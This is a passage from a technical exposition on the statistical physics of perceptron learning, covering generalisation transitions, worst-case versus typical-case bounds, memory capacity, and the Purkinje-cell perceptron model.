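| Large $\alpha$ | $0.40/\sqrt\alpha$ | $0.625/\alpha$ | $0.50/\alpha$ | $0.442/\alpha$ |

Up to a load of a little over 2, the Hebb student generalises better than a random student that fits every training example, even though the Hebb student misclassifies some of them. With few examples, the region of consistent weights is wide and most of it lies far from the centre, whereas the Hebb rule averages over all the examples. At higher loads the Hebb student generalises worse than the random student, and it needs about 1,600 examples per weight to reach an error of 1 per cent, compared with 62 for the random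 student, 50 for the student of maximum stability and 44 for the vote.

### The jump to perfect generalisation

If teacher and student both have binary weights, the student's error drops abruptly from 26 per cent to zero at a load of about 1.245.

One can see how this happens by counting students according to the fraction $d$ of their weights that differ from the teacher's. There are about $e^{Ns(d)}$ of them, where

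$$s(d)=-d\ln d-(1-d)\ln(1-d).$$

Their overlap with the teacher is $1-2d$, so they disagree with it on a new input with probability $\varepsilon(d)=\frac1\pi\arccos(1-2d)$. They fit all $P$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^P$. The expected number that survive is therefore about

$$\exp\Big\{N\big[s(d)+\alpha\ln\big(1-\varepsilon(d)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term in the square bracket is an entropy, which favours large $d$ because there are many more ways to get many weights wrong than a few. The second is a penalty for errors, which favours small $d$. Close to the teacher the penalty is larger, because $\varepsilon$ is about $\frac2\pi\sqrt d$, which shrinks more slowly than $s$ as $d$ goes to zero. For example, students with one wrong weight in a thousand have an entropy of 0.008 but an error of 0.020, so at a load of 1 it's extremely unlikely that any survive. Among students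 with a fifth of their weights wrong, the entropy is 0.50 and the penalty only 0.35, so there are exponentially many survivors.

The consistent students other than the teacher thus all lie at some distance from it, across a gap that contains no consistent students. More examples reduce the number of these students but cannot move them gradually across the gap. Once the examples have ruled them all out, only the teacher is left. With continuous weights there is no such gap, because weight vectors can be arbitrarily close to the teacher.

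This count is an annealed average, so it puts the jump at too high a load. The expected number of wrong students that fit all the examples falls below one at a load of 1.448. For 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples, that number is still about $10^{20}$, although typically no wrong student fits. The quenched calculation puts the transition at 1.245, the load at which the typical entropy of these students reaches zero. Györgyi obtained the transition in 1990, as did Sompolinsky, Tishby and H. Sebastian Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*.

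The value is also close to the minimum for any method. Each label provides at most one bit, and identifying the teacher requires $N$ bits, so no student can do it with fewer than $N$ examples. At the jump, each label has provided 0.80 bits on average.

Eric Baum and Yuh-Dauh Lyuu gave the first rigorous proof of such a transition in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. They showed that at a load of 2.0821 the probability that any wrong student fits is about $2^{-\sqrt N}$. Lyuu and Rivin lowered the load to 1.448 in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* by analysing the expected number of wrong students that fit. Below 1.448 this number grows exponentially, so their method could not reach the physicists' lower value. They also reported numerical calculations for up to 1,000,002 weights.

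The jump is sharp only in large systems. A student that differs from the teacher in a single weight disagrees with it on a fraction of inputs that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, and in a small perceptron it may fit all the examples by chance. At a load of 1.3, the expected number of such students that fit all the examples is about 0.3 in a perceptron with 25 weights, but only about 0.02 in one with 100. Checking every weight vector is feasible only for the smaller size, where the jump is still blurred.

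### A state that outlives its solutions

Above a load of 1.245 the examples determine the teacher, but a student may still not find it. Lucibello and Malatesta plot the entropy of the consistent students against their overlap with the teacher. The curve has one peak at the teacher, where $R=1$ and the entropy is zero, and another at a smaller overlap. The second peak is higher at loads below 1.245. At loads above 1.245 its entropy is negative, so there are no consistent students at that overlap, but it remains a peak until the load reaches 1.492.

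Physicists call such a state metastable. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point, although ice would have a lower free energy, because it has to pass through less favourable states to freeze. In the perceptron, the metastable state contains students that make few errors on the examples but are far from the teacher. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung identified it as a spin-glass state. A search that changes a few weights at a time to reduce the errors can get trapped there, because students closer to the teacher are too rare to guide it.

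This delay can be calculated exactly for approximate message passing, a simplified form of the message-passing methods that find binary weights for random labels. Gabrié and colleagues explain that in large systems, the states where this algorithm stops correspond to the stationary points of the replica formula. If it starts without information about the teacher, it therefore stops at the poor overlap until that solution disappears at 1.492. Between 1.245 and 1.492, trying all $2^N$ weight vectors would find the teacher, but this is infeasible for large $N$. The calculation does not prove that every other fast algorithm fails in this range.

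### Four kinds of learning curve

The same trade-off between entropy and error determines whether other learning machines improve gradually or suddenly. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) studied this trade-off for students that learn with random noise, at a temperature $T$ that plays the same role as in Gardner and Derrida's theory of errors above capacity. The paper covered both rules that the student can represent exactly and rules that it cannot.

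They also used two approximations that avoid replicas. One is the annealed average, which gave 1.448 in place of 1.245 above. The other is the limit of high temperature, in which each example has little influence and the student needs a great many of them. With so many examples, a student's average error on them is almost the same as its generalisation error, and the randomness of the sample no longer matters. The student then settles where

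$$\frac{\alpha}{T}\,\varepsilon-s$$

is smallest, with $s$ the entropy per weight of the students whose error is $\varepsilon$.

This makes it easy to compare four simple machines. Here $a$ denotes $\alpha/T$. The usual perceptron outputs the sign of its weighted sum, while a linear unit outputs the sum itself. The linear unit's error is half the average squared difference between its output and the teacher's, which equals $1-R$.

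| Weights | Output | Error at large $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Linear | $1/(2a)$ |
| Continuous | Sign | $1/a$ |
| Binary | Linear | $2e^{-2a}$ |
| Binary | Sign | zero after a jump at $a\approx1.70$ |

With continuous weights, the entropy near the teacher behaves like the logarithm of the angle between student and teacher, so it falls without limit as the angle shrinks. This always keeps the student at a small angle from the teacher, and the error falls as a power of the number of examples. With binary weights the entropy stays finite, but that alone does not make learning sudden, because the outcome also depends on how the error grows when a few weights are wrong. In the linear unit the error is $2d$, which is smaller than the entropy when $d$ is small, so a few wrong weights persist and gradually disappear. With a sign output the error grows as $\sqrt d$, which produces the gap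 and the jump.

For networks whose training error varies smoothly with continuous weights, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found in 1990 that the generalisation error always ends up falling as the inverse of the number of examples. Their numerical studies of single-layer perceptrons supported both this gradual learning and the jump. In the longer paper of 1992, the two approximations agreed well with the exact replica theory for perceptrons learning rules that they could represent. Seung and colleagues then assumed that the same would hold for networks with several layers, and used the approximations to classify the possible learning curves. For those networks, the classification is therefore a conjecture. The idea was also useful outside physics, where Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, developed it into bounds that can reproduce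 both power laws and sudden transitions.

### Noise and rules the student cannot represent

Urbanczik calls the assumption that the teacher is a perceptron "rather unrealistic". A simple way to relax it is to introduce noise, by perturbing the teacher's weighted sum or flipping some of its labels at random. The student's error relative to the noise-free teacher still depends only on $R$.

The Hebb rule handles flipped labels well. If each label is wrong with probability $p$, the average contribution of an example along the teacher's direction shrinks by a factor of $1-2p$ while the random part stays the same, which is equivalent to multiplying the load by $(1-2p)^2$. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the student needs 56 per cent more examples to reach the same error, but with enough examples it can still get arbitrarily close to the teacher.

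Students that try to fit every example have more trouble with noisy labels, because beyond some load no weights can satisfy them all, and the student can only minimise its number of errors. Replica symmetry then fails at low temperature, as it did for random labels above capacity. Making fewer errors on the examples also need not improve generalisation, because some of the labels the student fits are wrong. Seung and colleagues found that for rules the student cannot represent, the generalisation error does not always rise with the temperature, so some randomness in training can help. For flipped labels, a Bayesian analysis gives the best temperature, which depends on the load and the noise level. Since the noise level may be unknown, Urbanczik considers it reasonable to minimise the training error, even though this is not optimal.

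A student may also be unable to match its teacher even when the examples contain no noise. Suppose the teacher's weights are Gaussian and the student's must be ±1. The best student copies the sign of each teacher weight, which gives an overlap of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. Even with unlimited examples, the student's error cannot fall below 21 per cent. In general, neither the high-temperature limit nor the annealed average predicts the correct shape of the learning curve for such rules. The random choice of examples matters much more for these rules than for those the student can match, and a true spin-glass phase can appear.

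## Typical cases against worst cases

The physicists' learning curves hold for random inputs and a teacher that is itself a perceptron. Computer scientists meanwhile developed a theory of generalisation that assumes almost nothing about either. Its results are much weaker for any particular problem, and in the 1990s the two groups disagreed about which kind of result was worth having. The argument resumed in 2017, after researchers found that large networks can memorise random labels, as a perceptron can.

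### A guarantee and a prediction

In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis published conditions under which every rule in a class makes errors about as often on the examples as on new inputs. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined learning as a task in which a student must succeed for any distribution of inputs and any rule in a given class. The student's error must stay below a chosen $\varepsilon$, except on unlucky sets of examples, which may occur only with a small probability $\delta$. Researchers combined the two theories and found that the number of examples needed depends mainly on the VC dimension. The examples must be independent, and new inputs must come from the same distribution.

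Physicists choose one input distribution and one kind of teacher, then calculate the error that a student almost always has. They can compare the resulting error curve with an experiment point by point. A worst-case guarantee only sets an upper limit on the error, so it remains true even if every student does far better.

For perceptrons that fit all their examples, a guarantee follows from Cover's count. Suppose that some perceptron fits all $P$ examples but has an error above $\varepsilon$. On a second, imaginary sample of $P$ examples it would make at least $\varepsilon P/2$ errors at least half of the time. Now mix the two samples and divide them into halves at random. The chance that all of these errors fall in the second half is at most $2^{-\varepsilon P/2}$. Perceptrons can label the $2P$ inputs in at most $C(2P,N)$ ways, so the probability that such a perceptron exists is at most

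$$2\,C(2P,N)\,2^{-\varepsilon P/2}.$$

Anselm Blumer and colleagues published the bound in this form in 1989. For a large perceptron with a load of at least 1, the probability is negligible once $\varepsilon$ exceeds

$$4\,h\!\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha}\right)\approx\frac{2}{\alpha}\log_2(2e\alpha),\qquad h(x)=-x\log_2x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

Engel and Van den Broeck (1993), in *Systems that can learn from examples*, used the replica method to calculate an intermediate quantity, the error of the worst student that fits all the examples. The inputs are still random and the teacher is still a perceptron. Under replica symmetry, this error approaches $1.5/\alpha$. Engel and Fink (1993), in *Statistical-mechanics calculation of Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds for perceptrons*, also treated binary weights.

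| Load | Random consistent student | Worst consistent student | Guarantee for any inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2% | 15% | none (above 100%) |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.15% | 2.5% |

Below about 29 examples per weight, the guaranteed bound on the error is above 50%, which is worse than random guessing. At $\alpha = 100$ examples per weight, the bound is 29 times the typical error. Considering the worst student instead of a random one accounts for a factor of only 2.4, and the remaining factor of 12 comes from covering all possible inputs and from slack in the proof. However, the bound's dependence on $\alpha$ cannot be improved much, because it must hold for all consistent students on Gaussian inputs, where the worst student's error falls no faster than $1/\alpha$.

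### What the physicists assume

Critics can easily object to the assumption of independent Gaussian inputs, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, are strongly correlated. Physicists reply that their calculation only needs the weighted sums of the inputs to be Gaussian. Urbanczik gives an argument by Opper that this holds for most weight vectors if all inputs have about the same length and any two are nearly at right angles. But the weight vectors that fit the examples are a vanishing fraction of all weight vectors, so they could all be exceptions. Urbanczik does not expect this to cause trouble, but he concedes that proving so would be difficult.

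The theory for Gaussian inputs can fail in extreme cases. Suppose each input has a single nonzero component, of fixed size and in a random position. These inputs meet Opper's conditions, yet each label reveals only the sign of one weight. After $\alpha N$ examples, a fraction $e^{-\alpha}$ of the weights has not appeared in any example, and the student has to guess their signs. Its error is $\frac12e^{-\alpha}$, or 0.3 per cent at a load of 5, where the theory for Gaussian inputs gives 12 per cent. The results therefore extend well beyond Gaussian inputs, but physicists have no simple test for how far.

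If the inputs favour no direction, the assumption about how the teacher's weights were chosen does not affect the learning curve, because every teacher on the sphere gives the same one. But the teacher still has to be a perceptron, or to differ from one in a known way, and in practice nobody knows what kind of rule produced the data. Physicists responded by solving the problem for many kinds of teacher, including noisy ones and ones that the student cannot match. A user still has to decide which of these cases resembles the problem at hand.

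Learning theorists also object to taking $N$ to infinity, since their guarantees hold for a perceptron with ten weights as well as for one with a million. They usually fix the machine and let the number of examples grow. Haussler and colleagues, who included both computer scientists and physicists, defended the physicists' limit, arguing that experimenters describe the size of a data set as half, twice or ten times the number of weights.

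The replica method attracted the most suspicion, but it matters least in this dispute because mathematicians have since proved its result for a random student and a perceptron teacher. The physicists' curves are less certain when the labels are so noisy that no student can fit them all.

### Loose bounds and missed drops

Researchers who worked on worst-case bounds knew that the bounds were loose. Holden and Niranjan (1994) called the early predictions of how many examples a network needs "rather impractical". Twenty years later, in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, Bottou (2014) still found that the bounds were often very loose on practical problems, although he considered the theory a major conceptual breakthrough. In some experiments with handwritten digits, networks generalised well from fewer examples than they had weights, a range in which the bounds give no information.

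Vapnik suggested that back-propagation reaches only a limited subset of the functions a network can represent, in which case the relevant dimension would be smaller than the VC dimension. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the guarantee depend on the training algorithm, which the original theory left out. A stronger defence is that the bound is loose largely because it is so general. For any class of rules, there is some distribution of inputs for which the error is of the order that the bound gives, so nobody can improve the bound much without assuming something about the inputs.

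The same generality explains why the bounds miss sudden drops in the error. With Gaussian inputs, a student with binary weights reaches zero error at a load of 1.245. If each input has a single nonzero component, a student with binary weights still errs 14 per cent of the time at a load of 1.3, and its error declines smoothly. A guarantee for all inputs must cover both cases, so it cannot fall to zero at 1.245. It is still consistent with the drop, because the error can fall suddenly while staying below a smooth upper bound.

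### Between the two theories

One way to combine the approaches is to assume something about the teacher but nothing about the inputs. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, averaged over teachers drawn from a known distribution and related the error to the information in each label. If the vote of the consistent students is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the next label carries at least $2\varepsilon$ bits on average. All $P$ labels together carry at most $\log_2C(P,N)$ bits, since perceptrons can produce only $C(P,N)$ labellings, and later labels carry no more on average than earlier ones. The vote's error after $P$ examples is therefore at most

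$$\frac{\log_2 C(P,N)}{2P}.$$

For a large perceptron this is 23 per cent at a load of 10 and 4 per cent at 100, for any distribution of inputs. These figures are far above the 4.4 and 0.44 per cent that physicists calculated for Gaussian inputs, but much better than the guarantee for every teacher and every consistent student.

Haussler, Kearns, Seung and Tishby took the opposite route in their work of 1994, which they published in a journal in 1996. They fixed the inputs and the teacher but required a guarantee for every consistent student. Their starting point was the standard argument for a class with a finite number $|F|$ of rules. A rule with error $\varepsilon$ fits $P$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^P$. If one treats every rule whose error is above $\varepsilon$ as though its error were exactly $\varepsilon$, the expected number of such rules that survive is at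 most $|F|(1-\varepsilon)^P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every consistent student then has an error of at most

$$\frac{\ln(|F|/\delta)}{P}.$$

For binary perceptrons $|F|=2^N$, and the bound is about $0.69/\alpha$. Most binary perceptrons differ from the teacher in about half of their weights, so their error is near 50 per cent and a few examples rule them out. The bound is loose because its derivation gives them the same chance of fitting all the examples as a student that is almost right.

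Haussler and colleagues instead sorted the rules into "shells" of equal error and gave each shell its own probability of survival. Physicists had used this annealed count for the jump, and Haussler and colleagues turned it into a theorem. Let $s(\varepsilon)$ again be the entropy per weight of the rules with error $\varepsilon$. In the limit of large $N$, no consistent student has an error above the largest $\varepsilon$ at which $s(\varepsilon)$ equals the penalty $-\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. This bound moves towards smaller errors as the load increases. If $s(\varepsilon)$ has several peaks, the bound can fall in several steps. A lower peak can also have no effect on the bound if there is a high peak at large errors, because by the time the examples have eliminated the many rules in the high peak, they have also eliminated the few in the lower one.

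For binary perceptrons, the shell bound drops to zero at a load of 1.448. In a perceptron with 1,000 weights, a student with one wrong weight has an error of 2 per cent. The shell bound falls below this after about 1,450 examples, and the simple bound only after about 34,000.

The difference is even larger for a student that has to learn which of 1,024 yes-or-no inputs must all be "yes" for the answer to be "yes". If the true rule requires none of them, the answer is always "yes". About half of the inputs in a random example are "no", which eliminates every rule that requires any of those inputs. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong rule survives is about one in a thousand, whereas the simple argument requires more than 1,024 examples. But if the correct answer is always "no", the error falls only gradually, although the class of rules and the inputs are the same. A bound that depends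 on neither the inputs nor the true rule is the same in both cases.

The theory also covers teachers that the student cannot match. Haussler and colleagues considered students with binary weights, at least a certain share of which must differ from the teacher's. If the best of these students still errs more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the bound no longer has a sudden drop.

These bounds answered the complaint that the physicists' results were not rigorous, but calculating $s(\varepsilon)$ requires knowing the distribution of the inputs. Haussler and colleagues therefore called their theory descriptive rather than prescriptive. The theory also requires a finite number of rules, so it does not apply directly to continuous weights. They suggested replacing an infinite class with a finite set of representatives, but found no clearly best way to do it. An extension to infinite classes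 was also less pressing because they knew of few natural ones whose error does not fall as a power law.

### An experiment with 50 inputs

A few years earlier, Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, had compared the bounds with actual learning curves. They trained single-layer networks with 50 inputs to decide whether the sum of the inputs was above 25. The inputs were 0 or 1 in one task and real numbers between 0 and 1 in the other. They trained 20 networks for each training set size, from 40 to 500 examples, and tested each network on 2,048 new inputs.

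With real-valued inputs, the error fell as the inverse of the number of examples, and the curve stayed within a small constant factor of one of the theoretical bounds. With binary inputs, the error fell exponentially. Networks with a hidden layer showed the same patterns on harder versions of the tasks, though less clearly for binary inputs. All the curves lay below the bounds. The worst-case theory therefore greatly overestimated the error for binary inputs but gave roughly the right curve for real-valued ones. Cohn and Tesauro suggested from this that the theory might be more relevant to average performance than people had realised.

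Physicists had predicted that the error could fall exponentially if there was a gap between perfect students and the next best. The journal version, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992), reported no evidence of such a gap. The small size of the network more likely explains why the binary task was easy. The number of 1s among 50 binary inputs is a whole number, so every input is at least half a unit, or 0.14 standard deviations, from the boundary. Once the student is within about 8 degrees of the teacher, the remaining errors quickly become rare. In a very large perceptron, the empty strip around the boundary closes, and binary and Gaussian inputs give the same learning curve. If this explanation is right, the experiment supports the learning theorists' objection to the limit of infinite $N$, because that limit removes the effect that made the binary task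 easy.

### Random labels again

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained large image-recognition networks on images with randomised labels. The networks fitted these labels easily, although there was no rule to learn. Networks of the same kind generalised well when the labels were correct. Most of the usual remedies for overfitting made little difference. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) summarises the findings and gives early stopping as the exception.

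The result was a problem for worst-case theory because many of its bounds depend on how well a machine can fit random labels. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R$ is the share of random labels that the best weights get right minus the share they get wrong, averaged over many sets of labels. With enough examples, the error on new inputs exceeds the error on the examples by at most about $\mathfrak R$. A machine that can fit any labels has $\mathfrak R=1$, so the bound allows any error up to 100 per cent.

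Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, pointed out that physicists had been calculating this quantity since the 1980s. If $e$ is the smallest fraction of random labels that a perceptron must get wrong, then

$$\mathfrak R=1-2e,$$

and $e$ is what Gardner and Derrida calculated in 1988. It is zero up to a load of 2, so the bound is useless there, yet at that load a student of maximum stability errs on only 19 per cent of new inputs if a teacher provides the labels. The perceptron therefore has the property that seemed so puzzling in large networks. At a load of 10, Gardner and Derrida's formula gives a bound of 68 per cent, compared with a typical error of 6 per cent.

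The bound improves slowly with more data. The Hebb rule is one way of fitting random labels, so $\mathfrak R$ is at least the value the Hebb rule achieves, about $0.8/\sqrt\alpha$. Guaranteeing an error of 1 per cent with this bound therefore takes at least 6,400 examples per weight, while a random consistent student typically reaches that error with 62.

Abbara and colleagues also used learning theory to correct a result from statistical physics. The VC dimension bounds $\mathfrak R$ above by a constant times $1/\sqrt\alpha$, but the replica-symmetric formula decays more slowly, as $\alpha^{-1/3}$, so it must be wrong at high loads. One step of replica symmetry breaking gives the correct power.

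Martin and Mahoney used statistical physics to explain why the networks overfit. They described training by two numbers, an effective load and an effective temperature. Randomising some of the labels lowers the load because it leaves fewer useful examples, and stopping early raises the temperature because it leaves more randomness in the weights. In solved models such as the binary perceptron, a small change in either number can move the model across a boundary from good to poor generalisation. On this view, a network trained with too many random labels has crossed such a boundary, and early stopping can restore good generalisation.

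The perceptron supports part of this picture. For the Hebb rule, randomising a tenth of the labels has the same effect as lowering the load by 19 per cent, although Martin and Mahoney's simple count of intact labels would give 10 per cent. Physicists had also found that a temperature above zero can improve generalisation when labels are noisy. The sudden boundary is more doubtful, because a perceptron with continuous weights does not have one and large networks also have continuous weights. Martin and Mahoney offered only a qualitative explanation and left the calculation for real networks to later work.

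Since then, researchers on both sides have paid more attention to which solution a network finds. Gabrié and colleagues wrote in 2023 that one aim of the physics is to learn why algorithms prefer solutions that generalise well when many others fit the data equally well. They added that replica calculations apparently fall short for deep networks in general. From the other side, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that established bounds can account for the behaviour of large networks if they do not treat all rules alike. For example, one can give each rule a weight $p$ before seeing the data, with all the weights adding up to 1. A rule that fits all $P$ examples then has an error of at most

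$$\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\delta)}{P}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A network may need rules of tiny weight to fit random labels and still find one of large weight when the labels are real, so its ability to memorise no longer makes the bound useless. The bound holds for any inputs and any teacher, but it is small only if the weights happen to favour rules like the teacher's. To choose them well, one has to make the kind of assumption about the teacher that physicists make openly.

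## Information storage and the Purkinje cell

A perceptron that memorises random labels stores information, even though it learns no rule. Physicists calculated how many bits each weight can hold, and in 2004 a group of physicists and biologists used the same theory to interpret measurements on the Purkinje cell, a nerve cell in the cerebellum.

### Patterns and bits

One can measure the capacity of a memory by the number of patterns it stores or by the information it stores in bits per synapse, and Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) calculated both for networks with binary synapses. A synapse is the connection between two nerve cells, so each weight of a perceptron stands for one synapse. If a fraction $f$ of the patterns should make the unit active, each label carries on average

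$$s(f)=-f\log_2 f-(1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

bits. A perceptron that stores $\alpha$ patterns per weight without errors therefore holds $\alpha\,s(f)$ bits per synapse.

Suppose there are 1,000 patterns. If half of the labels are active at random, writing them all down takes 1,000 bits. If only ten are active, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose the ten, and 78 bits are enough to say which one is correct. Combining the bits per label with Gardner's capacities for biased patterns gives these values:

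| Share of active outputs | Patterns per weight | Bits per label | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 3.9 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| 1/100 | 19 | 0.081 | 1.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 119 | 0.011 | 1.4 |

The number of patterns rises almost sixtyfold while the information falls by about a third. For very small $f$, the capacity grows as $1/(2f|\ln f|)$, and the information approaches $1/(2\ln2)$, or 0.72 bits per synapse.

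Sparse coding, in which few units are active at a time, also lets a simple learning rule approach the storage capacity of the best possible weights. Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, compare Gardner's limit with a version of the Hebb rule adapted to sparse patterns. With half of the units active, the rule falls far short of the limit. As the active share goes to zero, the rule's capacity approaches the limit, but very slowly. The estimated share in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, is about 1 per cent. At that level the rule still reaches only about a third of the limit.

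### The perceptron as a communication channel

Jean-Pierre Nadal and Toulouse applied information theory to such memories in 1990, including memories that make errors. In this view, a perceptron is a channel that transmits labels. The sender encodes $P$ labels in the weights by training the perceptron, and the receiver presents the same inputs again and reads the outputs. The received labels can all be correct below capacity, but above it some are wrong, and the receiver does not know which.

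Let $e_1$ be the fraction of active labels that the perceptron gets wrong, and $e_2$ the fraction of inactive ones. The information per synapse is then

$$I=\alpha\Big\{s\big[f(1-e_1)+(1-f)e_2\big]-f\,s(e_1)-(1-f)\,s(e_2)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the information in an output, and the other two subtract the part that comes from errors. Even a few errors remove much of the information. If the labels are balanced and 10 per cent of them are wrong, each one carries only 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit when there are no errors.

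Adding patterns can nevertheless increase the total information stored. With balanced random labels, the Hebb rule misclassifies 16 per cent of the patterns at a load of 1 and stores 0.37 bits per synapse. At a load of 10 it misclassifies 38 per cent but stores 0.45 bits. As the load grows further, each output becomes barely better than chance, but the total approaches $1/(\pi\ln2)$, or 0.46 bits per synapse. Unlike Hopfield's network, the perceptron has no feedback, so it does not collapse when it is overloaded.

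The best weights can store more. By Cover's count, the outputs carry at most $\log_2C(P,N)$ bits, whatever the learning rule. This limit is 2 bits per weight at a load of 2, about 4.7 at 10 and 8.1 at 100. Brunel, Nadal and Toulouse (1992), in *Information capacity of a perceptron*, found by a geometrical argument that the information grows as the logarithm of the load at large loads.

They also reported that the simplest replica theory does not give satisfactory results here. Gardner and Derrida's replica-symmetric error rate is too low at high loads. At a load of 1,000, it implies 17.6 bits per synapse, but the count allows no more than 11.4. The theory does work for a range of loads above capacity, for both balanced and biased labels, if the patterns must have a positive stability.

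### Weights that cannot change sign

Rosenblatt's rule can turn a positive weight into a negative one. *On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons* (Legenstein and Maass, 2008) points out that a biological synapse either excites or inhibits the receiving cell and usually does not switch. In 1989, Daniel Amit, Michael Wong and Colin Campbell proved that a modified perceptron rule finds weights that have the prescribed signs and classify the patterns correctly, whenever such weights exist. They also used Gardner's method to show that fixing the signs halves the capacity, from two random patterns per weight to one.

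Cover's count explains the factor of two. Each condition $w_i\ge0$ keeps the weight vector on one side of a plane through the origin, just as a pattern does, so the $N$ sign conditions act like $N$ extra patterns. If the inputs are Gaussian, no combination of signs is easier to satisfy than any other, so Cover's limit of $2N$ applies to the patterns and sign conditions together. The sign conditions account for $N$ of these, which leaves $N$ for the patterns.

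The same argument shows why many weights become exactly zero. In Gardner's theory without a required stability, the last solution at capacity touches about $N$ of its $2N$ walls. Here half of the walls come from patterns and half from signs, and the solution is equally likely to touch either kind. It therefore touches about $N/2$ sign walls, each of which sets one weight to zero. Without the sign constraints, these weights would become negative.

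Legenstein and Maass proved that requiring non-negative weights lowers the VC dimension, a worst-case measure, only from $N+1$ to $N$ for a perceptron with a threshold. But the constrained perceptron can learn every labelling of only rare sets of $N$ inputs. In their simulations with inputs drawn at random from a cube, the share of such sets fell exponentially with $N$. One reason is that a unit without negative weights cannot become inactive when more of its inputs switch on. The constrained perceptron was more capable when its inputs were sparse.

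### Marr and Albus

The cerebellum lies at the back of the brain and helps make movements precise and smooth. Purkinje cells provide the only output of its outer layer, the cerebellar cortex. Each one receives excitatory signals from more than 100,000 granule cells, whose axons are called parallel fibres, and from a single climbing fibre.

In 1969 David Marr proposed that the Purkinje cell is a perceptron whose inputs are the granule cells. Signals reach the granule cells through far fewer mossy fibres, and Marr thought that the granule cells make similar signals easier to tell apart. If each granule cell responds only when three particular mossy fibres are active, two patterns that share 80 of their 100 active fibres share only about half of their active triples. James Albus, who published a similar theory in 1971, added that a perceptron with more inputs can also classify more patterns,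 which follows from Cover's result.

Marr and Albus disagreed about the learning rule. Marr suggested that the climbing fibre strengthens the parallel-fibre synapses active at the same time. Albus objected that this could run out of control, and proposed that the climbing fibre signals an error and weakens those synapses. In the early 1980s Masao Ito's group found such weakening in experiments. Further evidence comes from animals that learn to close an eye at a signal that precedes a puff of air. According to the 2025 review by Brunel and colleagues, the puff at first triggers a burst of climbing-fibre responses in the Purkinje cells, and these disappear as the animal learns.

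Marr and Albus gave very different estimates of how many associations a Purkinje cell can learn. Marr estimated more than 200, assuming binary synapses and a suboptimal learning rule. Albus estimated 200,000, using Cover's limit and thus allowing negative weights.

### The test against recorded synapses

In *Optimal Information Storage and the Distribution of Synaptic Weights* (2004), Brunel, Hakim and colleagues compared the theory with measured synapses. They first checked in slices of rat cerebellum whether a Purkinje cell adds up its inputs as a perceptron does. Stimulating granule cells excited the Purkinje cell for only about 2 milliseconds before inhibition cut the response short. Inputs therefore had to be almost simultaneous to add up, and simultaneous inputs produced 95 per cent of the sum of their separate effects. The short window leaves time for at most one impulse, which supports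 treating inputs and outputs as binary.

Their model has 150,000 inputs with weights that are positive or zero, measured as the voltage each input adds. For patterns that should trigger an impulse, the sum must exceed the threshold $\theta$ by at least $\kappa$, and for the others it must stay at least $\kappa$ below $\theta$. At capacity, Gardner's method gives the distribution of weights as well as the number of patterns. A fraction $\Phi(B)$ of the synapses has zero weight, and the positive weights follow the tail of a Gaussian,

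$$p(w)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,w_s}\exp\left[-\frac{(w+Bw_s)^2}{2w_s^2}\right]\qquad(w>0),$$

where $w_s$ sets the scale. Without a safety margin ($\kappa=0$), $B$ is zero and half of the synapses are silent. As $\kappa$ increases, so does $B$, and the silent share rises towards 100 per cent.

Greater robustness requires more silent synapses. A typical pattern must bring the cell close to its threshold, which fixes the average weight. A larger margin requires the sums for different patterns to lie further apart, so the same total weight must be concentrated in fewer synapses. Concentrating it in a fifth of the synapses, for example, increases the random variation of the sums by a factor of about 2.2.

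In the mathematical supplement, Brunel and colleagues describe a learning rule that reaches this state. After each error, the rule changes the weights of all active inputs by a small amount and sets any negative weight to zero. At first, many patterns trigger unwanted impulses, and the repeated weakening drives synapses to zero. With 2,000 inputs, the rule learned 0.31 patterns per weight and silenced 78 per cent of the synapses, compared with theoretical predictions of 0.33 and 80 per cent.

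The measurements came from earlier experiments by Philippe Isope and Boris Barbour. From anatomical studies, they expected about half of the parallel fibres passing through a Purkinje cell's branches to form a synapse with the cell. But when they stimulated single granule cells, only about 10 per cent produced a detectable response, which implies that some 80 per cent of the synapses are silent. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the silent synapses individually. However, control experiments ruled out several artefacts, such as severed axons, and recordings in living animals also suggested that a large majority of the synapses are silent.

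Brunel and colleagues fitted their formula to the weights of 104 detected connections, with 80 per cent of all connections taken as undetected. The curve matched the measured weights well and gave an average weight of 0.015 mV, including the silent synapses. If the threshold is 10 mV, the fit also implies a margin of 0.8 mV and that about 0.4 per cent of granule cells are active at a time. A more general version of the formula, which does not assume that the cell is at capacity, put the load at $97\pm3$ per cent of capacity.

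The agreement is impressive, but the 80 per cent was an input to the fit, not a prediction. What the theory predicts without any adjustment is that at least half of the synapses are silent and that stronger synapses are always rarer than weaker ones. The data support both. The conclusion that the cell is nearly full is less secure, because it depends on the share of undetected synapses:

| Undetected synapses | Load relative to capacity | Stored associations |
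|---|---|---|
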